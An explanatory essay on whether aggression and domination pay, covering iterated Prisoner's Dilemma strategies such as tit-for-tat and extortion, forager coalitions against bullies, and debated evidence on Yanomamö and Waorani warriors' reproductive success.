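In some contests neither side can hurt the other, and whoever is willing to continue longer wins. If everyone gave up after the same time, a mutant that held out slightly longer would always win, so no fixed limit is stable. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random. If the prize is worth v, the probability density of accepting a loss of up to x is (1/v)e^(−x/v), which makes low limits more likely than high ones. The average limit is v, but the contest ends when the less patient side gives up, after an average loss of v/2 to each. Each side wins the prize half the time, which is also worth v/2 on average, so the average net gain is zero.

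### Meeting again

In the Hawk–Dove game, retaliation happens during the fight. Many wrongs, such as cheating in a trade, are over before the victim can respond, so punishment has to wait until the next meeting. Researchers usually study this with the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two traders exchanging sealed crates face roughly this choice, since either could hand over an empty one.

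Defecting in this game is closer to selfishness than to aggression, since it need not involve force. In a single round, it is always the better choice for a player who cares only about points, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Repetition can change this, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts that a simple entry called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Axelrod attributed success in the tournaments to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving a partner that reforms, and being easy to understand. Tit-for-tat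 can't finish a match with more points than its partner, since it never defects until the partner has done so. It won by getting good results with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

Let w be the probability that a match continues after each round, so that it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points per round, for a total of 3/(1 − w). An unconditional defector who meets tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Defection does no better than tit-for-tat if

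3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. When matches last two rounds or more on average, an unconditional defector can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players by outscoring them.

A defector that cooperates every other round is harder to keep out. Against tit-for-tat it gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). This is more than tit-for-tat players get from each other unless w is at least 2/3. Each defection earns it 5 points instead of 3, but if there is a next round, it cooperates while its partner retaliates, and it gets 0 instead of 3. The chance of a next round must therefore be at least 2/3 for the expected loss to cancel the 2-point gain.

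Retaliation also has trouble getting started. With w = 0.9, matches average ten rounds and the totals are as follows:

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional defector | 14 | 10 |

A lone reciprocator among defectors gets 9, because it loses a point by cooperating in the first round, while the defectors get 10 from each other. So a population of defectors resists a lone tit-for-tat player, just as a population of tit-for-tat players resists a lone defector. But if reciprocators make up a share x of the population, each reciprocator averages 9 + 21x and each defector averages 10 + 4x. Reciprocators therefore spread if they make up more than 1 in 17 of the population, or about 6%. They could spread from a smaller share if they lived close together. If the surrounding defectors almost always meet each other, a reciprocator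 outscores them when more than 1 in 21 of its matches are with other reciprocators.

The same game can thus favour either type, depending on which is common at the start. At w = 0.9, reciprocators need only make up more than 6% of the population to keep defectors out. At w = 0.4, defectors would beat them from any starting point. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) let strategies evolve as sets of genes and found that the population could settle on either cooperation or defection, depending on conditions such as the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced and how much they could remember.

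Tit-for-tat has won tournaments, but it isn't the best strategy in general. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. A strategy's success depends on which others have entered, much as a hawk's success depends on how many other hawks there are.

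### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share of the rewards, which researchers had generally assumed for decades was impossible. They described strategies that fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these set the opponent's score directly. Others, called extortion strategies, guarantee the extortioner a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Extortion resembles power-seeking more closely than plain defection does, because the extortioner controls the results of another player's choices.

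An extortioner needs to remember only the last round. Count each player's surplus as what they earn above 1, the payoff when both defect. Suppose the extortioner wants its surplus to be three times its partner's. After each round, it works out its own surplus minus three times the partner's surplus. If the result is positive, it has got more than its quota and becomes more likely to cooperate. If the result is negative, it becomes less likely to. Dividing the result by 26 is one choice of scale that produces valid probabilities:

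| Last round | Own surplus minus three times the partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26, or 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26, or 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) proves the guarantee with a different argument from Press and Dyson's original. The extortioner's rate of cooperation must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long match its changes must average out to zero. Each change is proportional to the extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's, so that difference must also average zero, whatever strategy the partner uses.

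If the partner always defects, both players get 1 point per round. A partner who always cooperates gets 21/11 points (about 1.91), and the extortioner gets 41/11 (about 3.73). The partner gains by giving in, even though the extortioner gains three times as much. Press and Dyson conclude that giving in is the best response for a player who only adapts to get a higher score. A player who understood what the opponent was doing might refuse, hoping to make the opponent back down. The match then resembles the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

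Extortion has a serious weakness in a population where everyone might copy it. If two extortioners meet, each ensures that its own surplus is three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Sooner or later they defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates, so each gets 1 point per round for the rest of the match.

Extortioners behave much like hawks against doves when they meet unconditional cooperators. A lone extortioner among cooperators gets 3.73 while the cooperators get 3, so extortion spreads. Cooperation also spreads when it is rare, because a lone cooperator among extortioners gets 1.91 while the extortioners get 1. The two types do equally well when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population. Hilbe and colleagues find this kind of coexistence in a simplified version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also show that other strategies, including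 tit-for-tat, can invade the mixture.

Adami and Hintze (2012) show in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a strategy can win its matches and still die out. They took one of Press and Dyson's strategies, which fixes the opponent's score at 2 points per round, and matched it against win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 points and switches if it got 0 or 1. The controlling strategy beats win-stay-lose-shift every time, by about 2.45 to 2. But win-stay-lose-shift gets 3 against itself, while the controlling strategy gets only 2 against its own copies, so win-stay-lose-shift drives it to extinction whatever the starting proportions.

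An extortionate or controlling strategy could avoid this problem if its users recognised each other and cooperated among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculate that the controlling strategy would then displace unconditional defectors if more than 20% of the population used it at the start. If its opponents could also recognise their own kind, that threshold would rise to 69%. Opponents could also imitate the signal its users rely on to recognise each other. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived.

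However, a strategy that does well in individual matches can still spread. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a reciprocal strategy, discovered by machine learning, that bases each move on the last two rounds. This strategy consistently outperformed a wide range of others in pairs, and it also came to dominate evolving populations while raising the level of cooperation.

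### How many rivals are there?

Extortion does much better in very small populations. In a population of two, the extortioner's partner is also its only rival, so it becomes the fittest player by beating that partner. In larger populations, the extortioner must also keep up with players who are doing well with each other.

Suppose one player who gives in is in a group with M − 1 extortioners, who each demand three times their partner's surplus. She gets the smaller share in every match. Each extortioner gets three times as much as she does from their match but nothing from its matches with other extortioners, so its average surplus per match is 3/(M − 1) times hers. She falls behind if there are two or three players in total, ties if there are four, and comes out ahead if there are five or more.

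Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations in which players copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Extortion did well only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer players with the payoffs used. In larger populations, it mainly helped other strategies spread. Extortioners do no worse against unconditional defectors than the defectors do against them, so they can gradually replace a population of defectors by chance. Unlike defectors, extortioners sometimes cooperate, and win-stay-lose-shift can then replace them. Tit-for-tat can break up a population of defectors in the same way.

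In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified "generous" strategies, the reverse of extortion. If cooperation breaks down, a generous player's payoff falls further below the full-cooperation level than its partner's does. In simulations with 2 to 1,000 players, defecting strategies tended to dominate the smallest populations, but generous and other cooperative strategies soon took over as population size increased. Populations of 100 that started out with extortion evolved towards generosity.

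The successful strategies limit their generosity. Stewart and Plotkin prove that, under weak selection, a generous strategy of this type can resist every rival in a population of N players only if its partner's loss is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times its own. This minimum is 80% in a population of three and falls to roughly 50% in a very large population. A player who absorbed all the losses would be easy to exploit, so a generous strategy must also retaliate to some extent.

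All these results assume that extortioners and their victims belong to the same population and copy the same successful players. Hilbe and colleagues also consider two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, or rulers and subjects. Extortioners in one population then meet only members of the other, so they don't ruin each other's scores. If both populations evolve at the same speed, neither extorts the other. But if the microbes adapt much faster, they do better at first and then evolve to cooperate with hosts that extort them. In one simulation the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Adapting slowly helps the hosts because they would otherwise tend to switch from extortion to constant defection, and the microbes would then stop cooperating.

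This is a much better case for the success of exploitation than anything within a single population. It suggests that an extortioner can do well for a long time if it never meets other extortioners and adjusts more slowly than its victims. But victims in these models can't leave or join forces, and either option could change the result.

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion earned more than generosity. It also describes an earlier laboratory study by Hilbe and colleagues in which generosity earned more, because people cooperated only half as often with extortioners as with generous players. The 2015 paper suggests that people in that study may have had too little opportunity to learn that giving in would raise their own scores. If so, extortion works better on people who have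 time to adapt to it, and is unprofitable when people quickly refuse to give in.

### Mistakes and strangers

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they continue to take turns defecting. They now average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it is equally likely to leave both of them defecting. If the match lasts long enough, they spend about a quarter of it cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter defecting together, for an average of 2.25, however rare the mistakes are, as long as both players make them equally often.

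One remedy is to forgive some defections. But forgiveness also protects deliberate defectors, since a victim can't tell an accidental defection from an attempt to gain 2 points. Even in a match that is certain to continue, a player can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

Win-stay-lose-shift recovers from an accidental defection without any forgiveness. The player who got 5 repeats the defection, and the player who got 0 switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a player who always defects. That player alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, which is what cooperators get from each other.

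Anonymity weakens retaliation because victims may not know who defected. If the victim recognises the culprit with probability q and forgives with probability g, a defection followed by a return to cooperation is unprofitable only if w × q × (1 − g) is at least 2/3. With w = 0.9 and no forgiveness, victims must identify the culprit at least 74% of the time. If they also forgive one defection in four, they must identify the culprit about 99% of the time. Among strangers who never recognise each other, q is zero, so defection is always profitable.

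An animal such as a deer can hit back during a fight even if it has never seen its rival before, so anonymity protects a thief or a cheat better than it protects an animal that attacks openly. But anonymity does prevent others from learning who is dangerous. In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, Johnstone (2001) added bystanders to the Hawk–Dove game who watch other animals' fights and adjust how they treat the contestants. He found that selection favours some eavesdropping when losing an escalated fight is harmful enough. Being watched won't necessarily make animals gentler, because if onlookers give way to known winners, a public victory is worth more than the prize alone, which gives animals another reason to fight.

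## Can weaker individuals stop a dominator?

Retaliation does little good against an opponent who wins nearly every fight. Weaker individuals can instead form a coalition, in which two or more act together against another, or they can leave. Many primates form coalitions, yet ape societies remain hierarchical. But human foragers who move from camp to camp often tolerate hardly any leadership among adult men, even though some are much stronger than others.

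### How foragers treat would-be bosses

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that followers in egalitarian societies dominate their leaders. He said that equality occurs under very different conditions, which suggests that people create it on purpose. The usual explanations had treated it as a by-product of ecological or social conditions.

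In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argues that humans, like chimpanzees and gorillas, tend to form hierarchies. But people also hate being dominated, so subordinates can unite against a bully. He thinks they must keep doing so or the hierarchy will return. Even in a band of equals, therefore, the group holds a great deal of power over each member, and it will sometimes kill to keep that power.

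The mildest sanction is ridicule. When the anthropologist Richard Lee gave some !Kung people in the Kalahari an ox for Christmas, they told him it was a bag of bones. A man named Tomazo explained that they also belittle the meat young hunters bring home, because a proud hunter may start to treat others as his servants and eventually kill someone. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists stronger measures, including disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination.

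In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control* (2000), Boehm argues that members of a band gossip about each other's behaviour, agree on who is causing trouble, and put pressure on that person together. They kill only as a last resort. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, the people most likely to be killed this way in mobile forager societies are antisocial men with a history of selfish aggression. Boehm also gives a practical reason for suppressing bullies. Hunters kill large game only now and then, so families eat more reliably if they share the meat, and a bully who takes most of it prevents this.

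### How good is the evidence?

Boehm surveyed 48 societies, but he describes the ethnographic evidence as slim. The evidence for his claims about prehistory is even less direct. Apart from the size of groups, archaeologists have found little that bears on how early humans controlled each other. Boehm infers the rest from what today's mobile foragers have in common and from traits that humans share with chimpanzees and bonobos.

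Not all foragers are egalitarian. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast. It also reports comparative evidence that equality is more likely where food is unpredictable, since sharing then protects everyone against shortages. So the food supply may matter more than Boehm's argument suggests. The two explanations are compatible, though, because unpredictable food could give people a reason to share while coalitions make sure they do.

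The equality is also mostly among men. Boehm deliberately leaves out domination within families. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* describes men as equal because each can deter the others, while the same groups may subordinate women and fight endless wars of revenge. Even among men, ridicule doesn't remove every advantage. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* notes that Hadza men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives. Among the Batek, another very egalitarian people, however, foraging success poorly predicted lifetime reproductive success.

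Many mobile foragers clearly do restrain bullies. It is plausible that nearly all humans did so for tens of thousands of years, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How fights could produce alliances

If apes also form coalitions, why don't they become equal too? Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, built a model in which alliances grow out of ordinary fights, without anyone planning them. Each member of a group has a fighting strength between 0 and 10, and an "affinity" towards every other member, which starts at zero and can become positive or negative. With their standard settings, the model works as follows:

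1. Two random members start a fight.
2. Every other member has a 50% chance of noticing.
3. Anyone who notices considers helping one of the two fighters, and if they decide against it, considers helping the other. The higher their affinity towards a fighter, the likelier they are to help.
4. The strength of each side is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength.
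5. Affinities between members of the winning side rise by 1, and affinities between members of the losing side rise by 0.5. Affinities between opponents fall by 0.5.
6. All affinities fade towards zero, by about 5% in the time it takes each member to start one fight on average.

Squaring the number of fighters in step 4 gives larger groups a great advantage. A fighter of strength 10 beats a lone opponent of strength 2 in five fights out of six. Three such opponents have a combined strength of 2 × 3² = 18, so they beat him in 18 fights out of 28, or 64%.

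Gavrilets and colleagues calculate the chance of helping a fighter from the helper's affinity x towards him:

h = 1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) · e^(−ηx))

Here β is the chance that an individual helps someone it is neutral towards, and η measures how quickly the chance of helping rises with affinity. With β = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the chance is less than 1% at an affinity of −5, 5% at 0, 39% at 5 and 89% at 10.

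Helping creates affinity, and affinity creates more help, but affinity also fades as members forget. Suppose shared fights add 0.1 to the affinity between two members per unit of time, while 5% of it fades. Their affinity levels off at 0.1/0.05 = 2, and they help each other only 13% of the time. If shared fights add 0.5 instead, affinity levels off at 10 and they help each other 89% of the time. The extra help leads to more shared fights. A small change in conditions can therefore turn a group with no alliances into one with at least one very strong alliance, whose members always support each other.

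In the simulations, five changes could cause this abrupt shift: a larger group, a higher chance of noticing fights, a greater readiness to help (β), a stronger effect of affinity on helping (η), and slower forgetting. Making losers grow closer to each other after a defeat had a similar but smaller effect. How much opponents came to dislike each other mattered relatively little.

Members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their strength, but members of different alliances can do very differently, so forming alliances doesn't necessarily make a group equal. To get a single alliance of the whole group, Gavrilets and colleagues had to let newcomers inherit social ties. Each newcomer replaces a member who has died and takes on the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. A large alliance wins more fights, so it gains more recruits when successful members pass on their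 ties more often. It can absorb everyone within several generations if newcomers copy these ties faithfully, but otherwise the group keeps a few separate alliances.

Even then the peace may not last. In some simulations, the winning alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, but broke up soon after the last one joined, because its members had only each other to fight. According to Gavrilets and colleagues, a group-wide alliance can't be stable if the four changes in affinity (between winners, between losers, and in each direction between opponents) average less than zero. With the numbers above, the average is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125. If defeat instead lowered the losers' affinity for each other by 0.5, the average would be −0.125, and a group-wide alliance couldn't be stable.

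Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that better memory, larger groups and greater awareness of other people's quarrels carried early humans past the threshold, while other apes stayed below it. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that apes and humans are on opposite sides of the threshold. The model also assumes some of the equality it produces, because members of a winning coalition always share the benefit equally, on average.

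### What gossip adds

In Calmettes and Weiss's (2017) *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, language produces a similar jump. The 15 men in the simulated band are entirely self-centred. Each has a single score, which combines his ability and desire to dominate with his resentment of being dominated, and peaks at age 25. A man joins a coalition only if he raises the coalition's score and gets a higher rank than he would have alone.

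A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which represents how well they can share grievances and plan together. For a coalition of N men, the factor is γ/(1 + (N/150)²), where γ measures language ability. The factor falls as the coalition grows because keeping up with more people takes more time.

Suppose the top man scores 0.9 and all 15 scores add up to 6. The whole group outranks him if γ is greater than (0.9/6) × 1.01, or about 0.15. The outcome in Calmettes and Weiss's main simulation changed at roughly the same value. Below 0.15, one man was always dominant. Between 0.15 and about 0.35, the group could usually outrank its strongest man but lost control when an exceptionally strong one reached his prime. Above 0.35, the group was always in control.

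Gossip makes these men's resentment more useful to them, so even a band of selfish men can keep any one of them from taking over. Calmettes and Weiss argue that the men would then have to share equally, since anyone who tried to dominate would provoke the others again. That argument is reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test it, because it doesn't track how the men divide food or influence after forming the coalition.

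They also tested what happens if some members shirk. They multiplied each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 and 1 that represented its members' effort. The transition still happened, at a γ of 0.18, but the group-wide coalition that finally formed always had an effort above 0.95. In effect, the simulation kept drawing coalitions until it found one with hardly any shirkers. Because it assigned effort at random, it didn't address the harder problem, in which each man decides whether to shirk.

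### Who pays to get rid of him?

Suppose that six people produce 100 units of food. A dominator takes 60 and leaves 8 for each of the others. Expelling him costs 30 in total, in injuries and lost time, and the remaining five can then have 20 each. As a group they gain 60 and pay 30, so expelling him is clearly worthwhile. For an individual, it depends on how many others help:

| Number of punishers | Cost to each | Each punisher ends up with | Change from 8 |
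|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −10 | −18 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | +2 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 12.5 | +4.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | +6 |

Anyone who doesn't help remove the dominator gets 20, so everyone hopes that others will do it. This free-rider problem may leave the dominator in place because nobody acts.

If expelling the dominator takes at least three people, an agreement among exactly three can hold, because anyone who backed out would leave him in place and get 8 instead of 10. But the two people outside the agreement have no reason to join, and nobody wants to act first without being sure of the others. If food determines how many children people have, free-riders also have more children than punishers in the same group, even though both do better than they did under the dominator.

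Whether a dominator does better than he would by sharing depends on how often such agreements succeed. Sharing equally would give him 100/6, or about 17. If he dominates and gets nothing when the others expel him, he can expect 60(1 − p), where p is the chance of expulsion. Domination therefore gets him more than sharing unless the others expel dominators at least 72% of the time. If they did so only half the time, he could still expect 30, and power-seeking would remain the fitter trait here.

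One answer is to give the benefits only to those who help. In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, bystanders get nothing from a victory, so they have no incentive to let others fight for them. In the example, all five people would join to avoid being left out, and each would end up with 14. But if three are strong enough to win alone, they could shut out the other two and get 33 each, or 23 after subtracting their losses from the fight. The three might therefore prefer not to have help, which would leave the other two worse off than before.

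Punishers might also earn a good reputation. Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014), in *Both Loved and Feared*, asked 414 students to read about a man called John. In one version, John stops a mugger from robbing an old man. In the others, he fights off his own mugger, gets into a bar fight, or watches a flash mob. Students liked him most when he protected the old man. The male students also rated how dominant he seemed, and their ratings were about the same for all three fights but lower when he only watched. In a second study, students liked a man who intervened in a bar dispute just as much when he failed as when he succeeded.

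With three punishers, each ends up 10 units behind a bystander, so punishing is the better choice if the reputation it earns later brings in more than 10 units of help. It is uncertain whether it would, because the students were judging strangers in stories and gave up nothing to reward them. In Gordon and colleagues' third study, participants also thought that only a dominant person could intervene successfully, and that a subordinate who tried would face a greater risk of retaliation. The people who most need protection from a dominator may therefore be the least able to earn this reputation.

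Expelling the dominator may be easier for some people than for others. If one of the five could do it alone by giving up 10 units, she would get 20 − 10 = 10, which is more than 8, so she would act without help. Anyone who can do it by giving up less than 12 has a reason to act. This is a good answer to the free-rider problem but a less reliable one to domination, because a person strong enough to remove the dominator so easily might be able to replace him.

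Foragers seem to handle this by starting with a response that carries little risk. Laughing at a boastful hunter is unlikely to provoke retaliation, especially if everyone laughs, and it may work before he becomes dangerous. If people believe that harsher punishment will follow, the group seldom has to impose it, but someone must still be willing to do so when a man ignores the laughter. Even gossip can be risky if its target finds out who started it, and Gordon and colleagues note that third-party punishment (punishing someone for harming somebody else) can collapse when its targets can retaliate.

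None of these answers works everywhere. They work best in combination, and in small groups where people can see who helped, talk privately and share the risk.

### Leaving instead

A person can walk away from a bully without persuading anyone else to make a sacrifice. In the example, anyone who could get more than 8 in another band would gain by leaving, even alone. If all five left, the dominator would have nobody to take food from. Boehm reports that forager families often move between bands. Other animals can leave too, as female water striders do when males harass them.

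In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) modelled this with a version of the Hawk–Dove game. In most of their simulations, 20 agents each visit one other agent per round and learn from experience whom to visit and whether to act as a hawk or a dove. They can behave differently as hosts and as visitors. Two doves get 0.6 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranking one gets f and the other gets nothing, so a larger f means a greater advantage from rank.

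Without ranks, the agents usually avoid fights by following a convention. For example, visitors might always play hawk and hosts always play dove, so each agent sometimes gets the larger share. With ranks, the convention starts to break down when f reaches 0.4. When the top agent meets a hawk, it can then get at least as much by fighting as the 0.4 it would get by giving way, so it has no reason to play dove in either role. If agents meet at random, the convention breaks down completely when f is around 0.7, and the top half then always plays hawk while the bottom half always plays dove.

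When agents can choose whom to visit, most of them keep following the convention at every level of f. Agents avoid hosts that always fight and usually win, so the bullies end up with few or no visitors. If one of the 20 agents is a bully without visitors and everyone else follows the convention, the bully wins every encounter but gets only the 1 per round from its own visit. The other 19 also get 1 from visiting, plus an average of 0.42 from hosting, so they do better than the bully on average.

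A hierarchy does form if ranks are fixed, because agents learn to visit those they outrank. But the lowest-ranked agents do best, since they receive the most visitors. If rank depends instead on how much an agent has accumulated, a successful host rises in rank, starts to bully its visitors, loses them, falls in rank and becomes peaceful again. Over the long run, all agents spend about the same time at each rank and earn about the same amount.

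This is a strong case against the claim that aggression always wins, because it doesn't depend on communication, courage or even a shared plan. But the bullies in it are fairly harmless. A host that gives way to an aggressive visitor still gets 0.4, which is better than having no visitor, whereas a real thief can leave his victim with less than she had. Hosts also can't turn visitors away, so agents can avoid visiting a bully but can't stop the bully from visiting them. If agents can't choose their partners at all, the protection disappears. Farmers with fields and stored grain can't leave as easily as foragers, which may be one reason hierarchy tends to develop after people settle down.

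### When coalitions help the dominator

Coalitions don't always form against the strongest individual. Gavrilets and colleagues point out that coalitions among apes mainly serve to maintain or change the hierarchy, and the ones that reduce inequality are usually small and short-lived. In chimpanzee communities, several males may hold the top position together. According to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, a top-ranking male bonobo usually owes his position to his mother's support.

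A dominator can also buy allies. In the group of six, he could give two of the others an extra 14 units each. They would then have 22, more than the 20 they could get if someone else expelled him. He would keep 32, nearly twice an equal share, and the three people left with 8 units would face three opponents instead of one. To prevent this, the other five must either trust each other to refuse such offers or make accepting them too dangerous.

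Weaker individuals also have to be able to talk to each other. In Calmettes and Weiss's model, gossip becomes less effective as a coalition approaches and passes 150 members. When this effect was strong, a population of 1,500 split into about ten coalitions of roughly 150 each. These coalitions might fight each other or choose chiefs to represent them. A dominator who can listen in on his subordinates or keep them apart could break up a coalition much smaller than 150.

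Weapons can help either side. If people can kill from a distance, each member of a coalition takes less risk in attacking a bully. But Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that hierarchy returned with the first states because control of weapons, food and information came to matter more than numbers. In their model, five people of strength 2 have a combined strength of 2 × 5² = 50, so they beat a man of strength 10 in 83% of fights. If an armoury raises his strength to 100, they win 33%. If their combined strength is also just the sum of their individual strengths, 10, they win 9%.

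## Do violent or selfish people do better in human societies?

If people gang up on bullies, violent men might leave fewer children than their neighbours. Anthropologists have counted warriors' wives and children in several small societies, and the results conflict. Psychologists have asked a related question about workplaces, measuring power instead of number of children.

### Killers among the Yanomamö

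The Yanomamö hunt, gather and garden in the forests on the border between Venezuela and Brazil. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon visited them many times between 1964 and 1997. In *Life histories, blood revenge, and warfare in a tribal population* (1988), he estimated that 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in killing someone, and that violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men. A man who had killed went through a purification ritual, after which people called him an unokai. Chagnon compared 137 unokais with 243 other men and reported that the unokais had more than twice as many wives and three times as many children.

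An unokai had not necessarily killed anyone. Singing to the Plants (2009) points out that a raider might have shot a few arrows at people running into the forest at dusk, then claimed to have killed someone. Other men went through the ritual after attacking an enemy by magic or shooting an arrow into his corpse.

Age is a more serious problem, because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. The unokais were much older as a group:

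| Estimated age | Unokais | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 5 | 78 |
| 25 to 30 | 14 | 58 |
| 31 to 40 | 43 | 61 |
| 41 and over | 75 | 46 |

Suppose killing had no effect on how many children a man had, and men in these four age groups averaged 0, 1, 2 and 5 children. The unokais would still average 3.5 children and the other men 1.7, because more than half of the unokais are in the oldest group.

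In *The discussion*, Chagnon and Fry (2011) disagree about how much age matters. Douglas Fry, also an anthropologist, estimates that the unokais were at least 10.4 years older on average, and that correcting for age removes 56% of their advantage in number of children. Chagnon replies that unokais still had more children when he compared men within each of four age groups, because they married earlier, stayed married longer and had more wives. But he had to guess ages by eye, and Fry points out that the oldest group covers about 33 years, so it could compare a killer of 70 with a non-killer of 42. Age probably explains much of the threefold difference. Chagnon had an estimated age for every man and could have shown how much, but he left the exchange without giving the averages Fry asked for.

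Chagnon's main critic, Brian Ferguson, challenges the broader theory that men's competition over women, revenge and status drives Yanomamö war in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami* (2015). He had earlier objected that headmen, who have more wives and children than other men, might account for the killers' advantage. Chagnon removed 13 headmen, 12 of them unokais, from the analysis and got almost the same result. Fry is not convinced, because Chagnon's earlier publications listed 20 headmen. In Fry's most far-reaching calculation, which corrects for both age and headmen, unokais have no advantage.

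It isn't clear that the headmen should be excluded, though. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* argues that if a man more or less has to kill to become headman, leaving headmen out hides one of the ways killing benefits the killer. That is a good reply if killing leads to the position, but if men become headmen for other reasons and then have to lead raids, Ferguson is right to want them excluded. Chagnon's figures don't show whether the men first killed before or after they became headmen.

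Leaving out dead men could be enough to reverse the result. Chagnon didn't count children whose fathers had died, and enemies often singled out war leaders. Suppose that 100 young men take up killing and 100 don't. Of the killers, 40 die before having children and the other 60 average 6 children. Of the peaceful men, 10 die childless and the other 90 average 4.5. A census of living men would show the killers with more children, 6 on average compared with 4.5. If the dead are included, the killers average 3.6 and the peaceful men 4.05. The real numbers may be very different. Traditions of Conflict calls the objection reasonable and says there is no known adequate test of it.

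### Raiders among the Waorani

In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid these problems. The Waorani forage and grow manioc in the Amazon, and they may have had the highest homicide rate of any society anthropologists have studied. They numbered about 500 at their first peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958, and missionaries ended most of the raiding over 14 years.

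Beckerman and colleagues interviewed 121 elders of both sexes and compiled complete raiding histories for 95 warriors, including men who had died. They ranked the warriors by number of raids and took age into account. The more aggressive warriors had fewer children who survived to reproductive age. *Singing to the Plants* reports that they also had fewer wives and children at every age, whereas Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* reports only that they did not have more wives or children.

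Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the spacing of revenge raids may explain why the Waorani differ from the Yanomamö. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals, in which a warrior could use his reputation to marry and have children. The Waorani aimed to eliminate the other side and had no custom of stopping once deaths on both sides were roughly equal. They sometimes raided over events from their grandparents' time.

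The spacing of raids could greatly affect survival. Over twenty years, a warrior with a 5% chance of being killed in each round of raids and reprisals would have an 81% chance of surviving four rounds, but only a 36% chance of surviving twenty rounds. Reprisals could also reach his family, since Waorani raiders sometimes killed small children. The Yanomamö population had grown over the two centuries before Chagnon's work despite the fighting, but Beckerman thinks the Waorani were well on the way to killing themselves off.

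SAR's *Waorani Warfare* describes a 2011 seminar where the research team and outside experts found several weaknesses in the data behind the Waorani result. Two of the 95 warriors had killed far more people than the rest, so they might have strongly affected the result. They may be the two men who, according to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, joined or provoked the vast majority of Waorani raids before their enemies killed them in revenge. The first analysis also covered only raids on other Waorani, though raids on outsiders, who usually had guns, might make up 20% to 25% of the data. The number of raids a man joined is also a crude measure of how fierce he was.

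The two studies also used different comparisons. Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who hadn't, while Beckerman and colleagues compared enthusiastic warriors with milder ones. About 60% of Chagnon's unokais had taken part in only one killing, although one had taken part in 16. Both results could be right if a little violence helps a man and a lot harms him. In a reply to Ferguson, Chagnon suggested that moderately violent men may do better than either peaceful or extremely violent ones.

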